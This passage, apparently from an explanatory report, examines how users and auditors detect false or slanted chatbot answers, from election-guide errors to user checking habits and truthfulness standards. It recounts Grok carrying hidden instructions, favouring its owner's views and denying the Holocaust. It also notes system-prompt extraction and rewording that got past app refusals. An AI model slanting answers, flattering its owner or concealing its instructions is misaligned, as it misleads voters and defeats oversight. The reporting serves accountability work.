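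A chatbot's choice of sources can also worsen without any visible change in the product. Claude initially used established voter guides from non-profit organisations, but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests, according to the investigation quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026).

The investigation traced at least one error from the Ballot Brief to a chatbot. The site said that Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, had supported a bill that passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated this. The site also combined two Californian candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile. These details come from a Chinese summary of the investigation, 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：一个几乎没人访问的网站，如何成为AI的信息来源？* (2026), which adds that AI had generated 16% of the sources the chatbots cited.

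For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for guides for addresses in every US county. The more than 3,000 guides they analysed contained frequent errors, including a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Many errors came from inaccurate websites that appeared to have been made with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for trusted organisations to supply election information, but this did not prevent significant errors.

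Both tests traced errors from websites to chatbots, but neither followed an error from a chatbot to a new website and then to another chatbot. Copying from websites is enough to weaken cross-checking, because a user who finds the same claim in a chatbot's cited source has confirmed only that the chatbot copied it correctly.

### Tracing two reports to one origin

Suppose an Ohio voter reads Copilot's false claim that Husted supported the bill, then finds a website that agrees. To tell whether the two reports are independent, the voter can start by opening the pages Copilot cites. If the website is the Ballot Brief and Copilot cites it for this claim, Copilot's answer only repeats the website, so their agreement doesn't confirm the claim.

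Now suppose the voter has found a different website, with no link to the Ballot Brief. Searching for an exact sentence from that site, in quotation marks, may turn up other pages that repeat it. This is a drawback when checking a claim but useful for finding copies. The page with the earliest date suggests where the claim began, although websites can change their dates.

Someone who copies a text may reword every sentence but keep the mistakes. If the second website also combined the two Robert Garcias into one person, it would much more likely have copied the Ballot Brief than made the same odd mistake independently. Accurate details are weaker evidence of copying, since two careful reporters would both get them right.

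The voter can also look up who runs each site. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) reports that researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found the same owner, Lincoln Media, named deep in the privacy policies of several local-looking news sites, from California to Pennsylvania. Common ownership is a good reason to count such sites as one source, though it doesn't prove that a story is false.

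The Senate's own record of the vote is a better source for the claim about Husted than any of these websites. It gives the date and the names of the senators who voted, and Husted is not listed because he was not yet a senator.

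## Incidents in which a chatbot's slant came to light

A voter can trace a chatbot's false claim about a senator to a website, but no web page reveals a slant that the developer introduced through the chatbot's hidden instructions or training. Several of the best-documented cases involve Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI develops and Musk promotes as "maximally truth-seeking". People can question Grok in public posts on X, Musk's social media platform, and everyone can read its replies, so a slant in Grok is easier to discover than one in a chatbot that answers only in private.

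### An instruction to ignore Musk's critics

In February 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 3, an X user asked it who spread the most disinformation on the platform and told it to print all the instructions it was following. According to eWeek, the list included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits the published screenshots to an account called Wyatt Walls.

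Chatbots sometimes invent instructions when a user asks for them, so the screenshots alone were weak evidence. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said an employee had added it without asking anyone, Musk was not involved, and the company removed it once people pointed it out (Nolan, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, 2025). xAI had released Grok 3 only the week before, so the instruction affected that model for a few days at most.

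Comparing Grok's answer with other sources would probably not have exposed the instruction. If Grok had named somebody else as the worst spreader of disinformation, no record could have proved it wrong, because people disagree about what counts. Grok told Nolan's magazine, *Fortune*, that Musk amplifies disinformation, which may mean that removing the instruction had worked. But Walls had managed to get a similar answer from Grok while the instruction was still in place.

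### "White genocide" in answers about baseball

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's instructions to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that for several hours that day, Grok answered questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about the country's white farmers that echoed Musk's posts.

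Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Chatbots' answers normally vary, but Grok kept making nearly identical points. Golbeck told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), that somebody had evidently written the response into Grok and accidentally made it appear far too often.

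By the next day the replies had stopped and X no longer showed them. Less than 48 hours after they began, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" but did not identify the employee responsible, according to CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions*. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions and to stop employees from changing them without review. In the same period, Grok questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust. xAI did not say whether the same change was responsible, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

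Nolan and Smith reported Grok's own explanation in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (2025). This explanation is poor evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible reason for its behaviour without any record of the cause. The company's statement is better evidence of the change, though not of who wanted it.

Golbeck's explanation implies that the employee's mistake exposed the slant. If the new instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, nobody would have seen it in an answer about baseball. People who asked about South Africa would have had to compare the answer with another source to notice the slant, and many would have had no reason to.

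### Looking up the owner's opinion

Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, showed users its reasoning before it answered. Within two days, several people had noticed that on controversial questions it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion first.

In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes paying for an account to test Grok himself. He asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison of the two sides.

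The news agency AFP reproduced the behaviour with a question about colonising Mars, although Grok did not mention Musk in most of its tests. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) also reports that Grok denied having instructions to consult him. The denial may have been accurate, since Willison found nothing about Musk in the instructions that Grok printed. His best guess was that Grok had learned who owned the company and inferred whose opinion mattered.

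xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the beliefs of Musk or xAI. Two days earlier, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025), the company had said it was also working on a fix to the model itself.

Publishing the instructions could not have exposed this slant, because they did not contain it. Checking "Israel" against a newspaper would not have helped either, because that answer was an opinion, not a factual claim. People discovered the slant only because Grok displayed its searches. A model that had learned Musk's views in training would not have needed to look them up, and its displayed steps might have shown nothing unusual.

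### A change that Musk announced

Users had complained of a broader shift to the right before Grok 4 appeared. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that an expert attributed the shift to new instructions telling Grok to assume some media information was biased. Musk had announced some changes himself. Here & Now reported in *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) that after Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning, and it became "low fertility rates", one of his own concerns.

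*The New York Times* measured the shift by asking Grok 41 political questions under the instructions that xAI had used on different dates. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues.

The newspaper also tested a version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses and that did not have these instructions. It gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. This is good evidence that the instructions caused much of the slant in the public version.

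Such a slant is hard to catch with a single check, as one of the answers shows. In June, Musk objected when Grok said that right-wing violence in America tended to be more deadly, a claim that several studies support. By July, Grok was saying that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. A user who compared the July answer with studies of deaths would not have found a direct contradiction, because the answer was about the number of attacks, not how many people they killed.

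In early July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI had told it to be "politically incorrect". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction behind this slant, but restored a version of it on 15 July.

Grok favoured Musk again that November, and more crudely, when it rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that xAI appeared to be deleting the posts. In a later *Washington Post* test, Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers, but on trans rights it took only a right-leaning position, which matched Musk's. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that someone intervened on that subject, although a match on one subject is weak evidence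 of intervention.

### Claims that historians had already refuted

On 17 November 2025, Grok answered questions in French beneath a post by a convicted Holocaust denier. It claimed that the gas chambers at Auschwitz, the Nazi death camp in occupied Poland, were for disinfection against typhus, not mass murder. Experts told Euronews that the claim contradicted overwhelming evidence.

Grok's post was still online two days later and had a million views, according to JusticeInfo's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and the Paris prosecutor's office added Grok's comments to an existing investigation of X. Grok reversed itself in later posts, according to AP's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation over child abuse*.

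Comparison with independent sources worked here because the claim was old, experts could recognise and refute it immediately, and a prosecutor had the power to act. A new falsehood about an obscure event would have faced none of these obstacles. It is also unclear how widespread the answer was, since the denier's post may have influenced it, and someone who asked about Auschwitz elsewhere might have received a correct one.

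In 2026, NewsGuard reported on Uncensored AI, a chatbot from a Nebraska company that advertises "unfiltered information". The chatbot had claimed that Israeli agents killed the conservative influencer Charlie Kirk and that Trump had staged the attempts on his own life. Influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X then posted screenshots of its answers to support such theories.

*Uncensored AI*, by Thomas and Schumann, describes Euronews' own test. The chatbot denied the Holocaust, said that the European Union rigged elections in its member states, and called the supposed replacement of Europeans by migrants a "documented policy". Asking the same question again sometimes brought a more nuanced answer. The company did not reply to Euronews, so publishing the results apparently led to no action. Customers who distrust newspapers may even find a chatbot more credible when it contradicts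 the newspapers, as Carl Shulman feared of products that flatter their users' worldviews.

### What people compared

Noticing a slant and confirming it often required different kinds of evidence.

| Case | What first gave it away | What people used to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore Musk's critics | Instructions that Grok printed | A statement from xAI |
| "White genocide" | Answers unrelated to the questions | Repeated tests, then a statement from xAI |
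| Searches for Musk's opinion | Reasoning that Grok displayed | The same question from other accounts |
| Shift to the right | Users' impressions and Musk's announcements | 41 questions under old and new instructions |
| Auschwitz | A familiar claim of Holocaust deniers | The historical evidence |
| Uncensored AI | NewsGuard's research | Official findings and earlier fact-checks |

Cross-checking with an independent source exposed the falsehoods about Auschwitz and those from Uncensored AI. In the other cases, people mostly compared Grok's own answers across users, questions or dates. These comparisons can't prove an answer false, but if an answer changes overnight and no event justifies the change, people have reason to ask who made it.

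A comparison of rival systems exposed a slant before the American elections of November 2026. The design studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate in each. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT recommended Democrats in 97%. The two systems chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

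The researchers sent their questions through an API, but the ordinary apps declined to answer them. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who led the study, replied that simple rewording got past the refusals and produced largely the same recommendations.

The disagreement revealed a slant but didn't show where it came from, so Parikh turned off web search for 30 races. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, while Grok made no choice in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three. This suggests that GPT's preference came from the model itself and that Grok's came largely from its searches and sources. However, UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens (words or parts of words) that the researchers could neither see nor remove,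 so hidden instructions may have contributed to Grok's preference.

### Whether users left

The accounts of these incidents include no figures on whether people stopped using the chatbots or trusted them less. Asking Grok "is this true?" beneath other people's posts remained popular on X until March 2026, when the company restricted it to paying subscribers, according to Futurism's *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes*. The scandals of 2025 evidently didn't end the habit, though some people may have given it up. Any drop in public questions after March could be due to the price instead of lost trust.

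### The cases nobody found

Known incidents are the ones that somebody exposed, so they can't show how many slants remain hidden. Suppose developers introduced 10 crude slants and 100 subtle ones, and people had a 90% chance of finding each crude one and a 5% chance of finding each subtle one. On average the public would learn of nine crude slants and five subtle ones, so most known slants would be crude even though subtle ones were ten times as common.

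The short duration of the known cases is misleading for the same reason. Journalists can say that the "white genocide" replies lasted hours because somebody noticed them, but there is no record of when an unnoticed slant began or ended. Grok's prominence in the record also doesn't prove that it is more slanted than its rivals, because xAI made more of Grok's answers, instructions and reasoning public.

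One study found a slant in ChatGPT's personalised answers that was too small to cause a scandal. In the last days before the 2026 elections, 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with its memory of earlier conversations turned on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer on a seven-point scale from favouring Democrats to favouring Republicans, without being told whether memory had been on.

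CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results in which, with memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). The answers differed mainly in emphasis. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation, so hardly any user had a screenshot that would have alarmed anyone.

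One person could not realistically have detected a shift of this size. By the usual statistical standards, a user would need about 1,600 answers with memory on and 1,600 with it off to have an 80% chance of finding it. Comparing answers to identical questions would reduce that number, but probably not enough for a voter to attempt the test. Audits that send questions from a blank account would miss the slant because such an account has no personal history for the chatbot to use.

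People who check a chatbot in one language can also miss a slant that appears in another. Thomas and Schumann report that Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, refused to answer Euronews' questions in English but mainly produced disinformation and pro-Kremlin statements in Russian. Someone testing it only in English would have seen only the refusals. Waight and colleagues needed systematic research to show how much commercial models' answers about China depended on the language of the question.

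Omissions are even harder to notice, and measuring DeepSeek's took a test of hundreds of topics. Refusals are easier to see, but a user has to make a second request to learn that they are selective. The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI* recounts a study by Meta's oversight board in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers against Trump and King Charles III but refused to write them against China's leader, Xi Jinping, or the king of Thailand. Someone who asked only for a flyer against Xi might have assumed that the model refused all such requests.

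Errors that anyone could check may still stay hidden until someone tests for them. In October 2026, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Tim Chambers, whose firm conducted the research, said the errors make you wonder "how much more there is to find". Anthropic objected that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of their testing through an API, but the nonprofit said that answers from Claude's website were comparable.

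Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by comparing two separate searches, and auditors could do the same with slants. Suppose one team found 20 slants, another found 15, and five were on both lists. The second team would have found a quarter of the first team's slants. If it also found a quarter of all slants, its 15 would imply a total of about 60, twice the 30 that the two teams found together. The true total would probably be higher, because both teams would tend to find the same obvious cases and miss the same subtle ones.

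## What users do now and what helps them check

Auditors can test only the subjects they think of, so some falsehoods are left for ordinary users to find. Researchers who ask users how often they compare a chatbot's answers with anything else get different estimates from researchers who watch them.

### What people say they do

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). The researchers work for Google and for the Ad Council Research Institute, part of a non-profit that produces public-service advertising. Seventy percent of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The researchers also asked whether people check its results and, if so, why and how. They received usable answers from 890 people, written in their own words.

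Of those 890, 75% reported checking at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, while 24% said they rarely or never checked. But "checking" can mean rereading a text for typos or tone. Only 25% mentioned comparing the output with other sources, often search engines and websites, and a few compared several AI tools. The question didn't list methods, so some of the people who wrote only "yes" may compare sources too.

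The answers may still overstate how much people check, because people tend to exaggerate habits that sound responsible, and the survey had just asked them how often AI makes mistakes and of what kind. Google also has an interest in the result, because its AI products look less harmful if users catch the errors, though Kelley and colleagues caution against putting too much of the burden on users.

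Some of the habits people described would help a falsehood last. About 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts something they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that these people may skip the check when the errors are hard to spot. Others had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the system.

Checking only a system's early answers makes sense if the system is equally reliable on every subject, but it works badly if the system is right about nearly everything except one subject. Suppose 1 in 50 of a user's questions concerns the subject on which a chatbot repeats a falsehood, and the user checks only the first 20 answers. The chance that none of those answers touches that subject is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so about two in three such users would stop checking before they met the falsehood. This can happen without any developer planning it, whereas the adviser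 in Joel Sobel's model earns trust in order to abuse it.

When people check, they may only ask the same system again. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 senior computer engineering students how they recognise a chatbot's false answers. Slightly more than half of the 96 useful comments described judging an answer by how it looked, such as whether it seemed illogical or too general. The other 46% described verifying it. Of these, 70% mentioned cross-checking with another source, such as a textbook or lecture notes, and 30% mentioned asking the same model again, asking it for a source or asking how confident it was.

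Asking a chatbot the same question again can expose an answer that varies, but it reveals little about an error the chatbot repeats every time. The students also had an advantage over people who ask about politics, because they could run the code a chatbot wrote and see it fail.

### What people do when researchers watch

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) describes the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who let an app record their activity. Google showed an AI summary for 18% of their 68,879 searches. People clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

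| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same click figures but warns that they do not show the summaries caused the difference. Google is more likely to add a summary when someone types a full question, and many such questions need only a short answer. Most searches also involve nothing anyone would bother to verify. The researchers collected only the first three sources in each summary, so they would have missed clicks on any others. Even so, few readers seem to use the links in a summary to check it.

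A small test suggests that people rarely click on sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students use nine chatbots and evaluate the accuracy of the answers, without telling them to look at the sources. ChatGPT had the highest click rate, at about 12%. The students mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. Twelve students are too few to establish a rate, but the result is consistent with Pew's.

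People who get news from chatbots say they click through to sources much more often. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. In the 27 countries where the survey asked about clicking, 42% of those users said they always or often click through to the original source, with 56% in South Korea and 26% in Denmark, Press Gazette reported. The share among all respondents in those countries was only 4%, mainly because only 9% used chatbots for news.

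The survey behind these figures covered almost 100,000 people, according to Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* (2026), but it recorded what people said they did. Early users are also unusually keen on news, so the share who click may fall if the habit spreads to people who care less about it. Encouragingly, chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify something or to learn about the source.

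About a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable. The chatbot is then judging the sources that might correct it. The Reuters Institute found such requests relatively common in places with low press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey. People there have good reason to doubt their newspapers, but Waight and colleagues found that where the press is less free, models tend to be more favourable to the government when answering in its language.

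In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answers, half of them deliberately wrong. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people checked regardless of the question, while others trusted the chatbot by default. Their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, predicted checking better than the answer's properties did. People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm manner.

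Participants who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not. Second chatbots did better than research on shared errors would suggest, probably because the researchers had planted the wrong answers in one chatbot, so other AI systems had no particular reason to repeat them. This is more like a developer writing a falsehood into one product's instructions than many models learning an error from the same text. The evidence is limited because participants chose where to look, and those who chose a second AI may have been more skilled to begin with. The questions also covered matters such as forests and plant diversity, not party politics.

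Many people already have a second chatbot available. In a February 2026 survey, about half of U.S. adults said they used AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Pew's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of adults in the same survey said they used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 14% Meta AI. With three smaller systems included, the shares add up to 116% of adults. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, the average user has used a little over two of the seven.

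People who use two chatbots don't necessarily compare their answers. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that people use ChatGPT and Gemini for many of the same things, such as shopping, but describes consumers as switching between them by task. To measure cross-checking, researchers would have to ask people how often they put the same question to both.

### Training, source labels and second looks

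Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, who study how people judge online information, introduced the term "lateral reading" to describe what they saw professional fact-checkers do. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, turned it into a routine called SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context.

Training in lateral reading has the best support of the remedies that users can apply themselves. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier research, that such lessons improve people's use of the method and the accuracy of their judgements. But learners still rely on weak signs of credibility afterwards, and the effects of information literacy lessons fade without reinforcement.

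The lessons were designed for web pages, so their value for chatbot answers is less certain. A reader can look up who owns a web page, but a chatbot's sentence may combine several pages or come from training text that nobody can identify. The reader has to investigate each cited page or search for the claim itself. Teaching people how to search matters, because in experiments by Aslett and colleagues, people who were told to search but not taught how became more likely to believe false articles.

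Making a chatbot's sources easier to reach can make people more aware of them without getting people to read them. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared several designs in an experiment, including a sidebar, a list below the answer and a list that users had to unfold. Looking through the list made up 32% of people's actions with the sidebar, compared with 19% when they had to unfold it. But in every design, people opened the full text of fewer than one source per message on average.

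*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) asked interview participants what they would like to see and showed them three mock-ups, including one in which clicking a citation opened an excerpt from the cited page. An excerpt would save time and might help a user notice when a page does not support the answer. But the interviews reveal only preferences. Only a test with false answers could show whether the excerpt helps people catch them.

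A label could also name a source's owner or political leaning. Schlichtkrull's warnings about sources helped models, but researchers need to test separately whether a label such as "funded by a political group" would protect human readers.

General warnings look less promising. Respondents in the survey by Kelley and colleagues disliked reminders that AI makes mistakes, which most of them already knew. They preferred advice to double-check, and some asked how to do it. But a message people like may still be ineffective, and Chen and Yang's newsletters changed little on their own.

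Caulfield also advises people to ask a chatbot to take a second look at the evidence, which demands more than asking "are you sure?" A good follow-up is to ask for the evidence on each side and the documents that contain it, so the user can open them.

The experiment by Si and colleagues indirectly supports Caulfield's advice. People who read ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim did better when its usual explanation was wrong, but worse when it was right. The experiment did not test the advice directly, and a chatbot may leave the same facts out of both answers.

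### Accurate help and learning to check

Churina and colleagues built Althea, an AI system that gathers evidence about a claim, and tested whether people who had used it could still judge claims without it. They recruited 961 Americans to judge claims about health, international relations and domestic politics. One group received Althea's verdict with its sources, another explored the evidence with Althea step by step, a third checked a claim alone, and a fourth read unrelated news. Ten days later, 601 participants returned and judged claims without Althea, including five that no group had seen.

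| Group | Correct right after the task | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and sources from Althea | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration with Althea | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Checking alone | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

People judged claims best while they had Althea's help. But after ten days, its users did no better on new claims than people who had read unrelated news. Even on claims they had already examined with Althea, their accuracy fell from about 85% to about 58%. Letting people explore the evidence themselves did not prevent the decline.

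The evidence that Althea's benefit faded is stronger than the evidence that checking alone teaches people to check. The researchers assigned the two Althea groups and the news group at random, but they recruited the people who checked alone later. Only 46% of that group returned, compared with 67–75% of the others, and people who enjoy fact-checking may have been more likely to return. If the dropouts had averaged about 47%, which is low but possible on questions with three answer options, the whole group would have scored the same 61% as the news readers. Churina and colleagues report that their lower estimate for the group still exceeds both Althea groups' results.

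The group also took the final test under the same conditions it had practised in, while Althea's users had lost their tool. "Checking alone" may have involved some AI, since participants could use any website or tool they normally would and the researchers didn't record which. Another reason for caution is that professional fact-checkers had already ruled on nearly all the claims, so a search could find a reliable answer. Aslett and colleagues used mostly recent stories, which had fewer reliable pages about them.

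Someone with one urgent claim to judge should use a good checking tool. But someone who can check claims only with an AI system cannot check that system if it persists in a falsehood. Schools and libraries might have people practise checking claims on their own first, then use a tool to see what they missed, although Churina and colleagues did not test that order.

*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied how 22 people combined AI with direct evidence to check statistical claims in an article. Participants had an automatic AI check, an AI chat, the underlying data and a tool for drawing charts. Some started with AI and confirmed its verdict by hand, some did the reverse, and others used both in parallel. They audited the AI's conclusions mainly with charts.

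Users in the study trusted AI more when several tools agreed. That is reasonable if one of the tools is the data table, but two AI tools may agree because they make the same mistake. The study was exploratory and shows how people work with such tools. A larger comparison is needed to test whether the tools make users' verdicts more accurate.

### What users cannot supply alone

Users can compare a chatbot's answers but cannot see the instructions behind them. Developers could publish those instructions and a dated record of every change to them and to the model. An auditor who noticed a sudden shift in the answers could then look for the change that caused it, as *The New York Times* did with Grok. Published instructions would not reveal a slant that comes from elsewhere, such as Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinion. Outsiders would also need a way to confirm that the published instructions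 are the ones in use.

Auditors need access to the product that the public uses, instead of an API or a blank account. Companies could provide it by letting auditors open many ordinary accounts with different histories. These accounts would have to look like everyone else's, or a company could give auditors better answers than other users get.

Users who find a falsehood need a place to report it. Respondents told Kelley and colleagues that they liked being able to flag wrong answers, but a report that goes only to the developer helps other users only if the developer acts on it. A public register could list the question, the answer, the date and the version of the chatbot, so that others could repeat the test. The register would attract mistaken complaints and organised campaigns, so staff would have to confirm entries before anyone relied on them. Satisfaction ratings can't replace the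 register, because users may rate a misleading chatbot more highly, as they did in the experiments by Costello and colleagues.

The case for all three measures rests on past incidents. Nobody has yet compared how long falsehoods last with and without them.

### Truthfulness standards and who would apply them

Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021 that AI systems should be required to avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard doesn't require anyone to establish what a system believed or trace the harm a statement caused. MyCity's answer about cash would be a clear case, because the law had been public for years. A mistake about an event that no reliable source had yet described might be excusable.

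Adjudication bodies would apply the standard to individual statements that somebody challenged, and certification bodies would use it to assess whether whole systems were reliably truthful. Either industry or the law could establish these bodies. Evans and colleagues argue that AI can be held to stricter rules than people because evaluators could test its statements automatically and in large numbers, and because an AI system's freedom to lie deserves less protection than a person's.

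The main objection is that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truth. A captured body could certify propaganda and penalise the chatbots that contradicted it. Because it would still look like a neutral authority, users might check even less than they do now. It could also favour one side without issuing a false verdict, by examining one party's favourite claims more often than the other's, or by reading one politician's exaggerations literally and another's loosely.

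Evans and colleagues suggest safeguards against this danger. AI systems should remain free to propose unconventional theories, as long as they present them truthfully. Adjudicators should not be tied too closely to earlier rulings, and the rules for AI should not spread to human speech. The aim would be to prevent egregious untruths without making every system give the same answers.

These safeguards seem better suited to honest mistakes than to a government determined to control the verdicts. Besley and Prat's model of media capture suggests also having several separately funded bodies, each free to publish its evidence, because a government would then have to silence all of them. More bodies make it more likely that somebody gains control of at least one, but the others could expose it by reaching different verdicts on the same statements.

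Even an honest body that judged one statement at a time would miss omissions and uneven treatment, so auditors would still have to compare whole answers.

### Checking one political claim

A thorough check might take half an hour, so it is mainly worth doing for claims that could change a decision. In an invented example, a voter asks a chatbot about Ana Ruiz, a mayor running for re-election. The chatbot answers that Ruiz cut the police budget by 12% last year and that violent crime rose as a result.

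1. The voter saves the question and answer, and notes the date, the language and whether the chatbot's memory was on. The chatbot may answer differently tomorrow.
2. The voter splits the answer into three claims: the budget fell by 12%, violent crime rose, and the cut caused the rise. Public records can settle the first two.
3. Before reading any more of the chatbot's reasoning, the voter opens the city's budgets for both years. Police spending fell from $200 million to $176 million, which is 12%. But a note explains that $18 million of the difference came from moving the emergency call centre to the fire department. The remaining $6 million is a cut of about 3%.
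4. The voter searches for the city's crime figures in neutral words, avoiding phrases from the chatbot's answer. The police department's own report shows a rise from 800 violent crimes to 840, or 5%.
5. The voter opens the two news sites that the chatbot cited. Both blame the cuts, and both leave out the call centre. They also have the same owner, so the voter counts them as one source.
6. In a fresh conversation, the voter asks a rival chatbot an open question: what happened to police spending and violent crime in this city last year? It answers that crime also rose by about 5% in two neighbouring cities that had not cut their police budgets. The voter confirms this in the state's statistics. If the rival had only repeated the first answer, it would have added little.
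7. The voter asks the first chatbot for the best evidence against its own answer. It now mentions the call centre, which it had left out before.

The claim about the budget is accurate but misleading, and violent crime did rise. The claim that the budget cut caused the rise has no good support, since crime rose just as much in the neighbouring cities. That doesn't prove the cut had no effect, because the cities may differ in other ways.

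One misleading answer is weak evidence that the chatbot is slanted against Ruiz. To look for a pattern, the voter asks about the previous mayor, who belonged to the other party and had moved the parking wardens out of the police budget. This time the chatbot explains the transfer at once. The voter now has a reason to try more pairs of questions about the two parties. If the difference persists, the voter can send the saved answers and the budget pages to the developer and to a local reporter, who can repeat the questions from another account.
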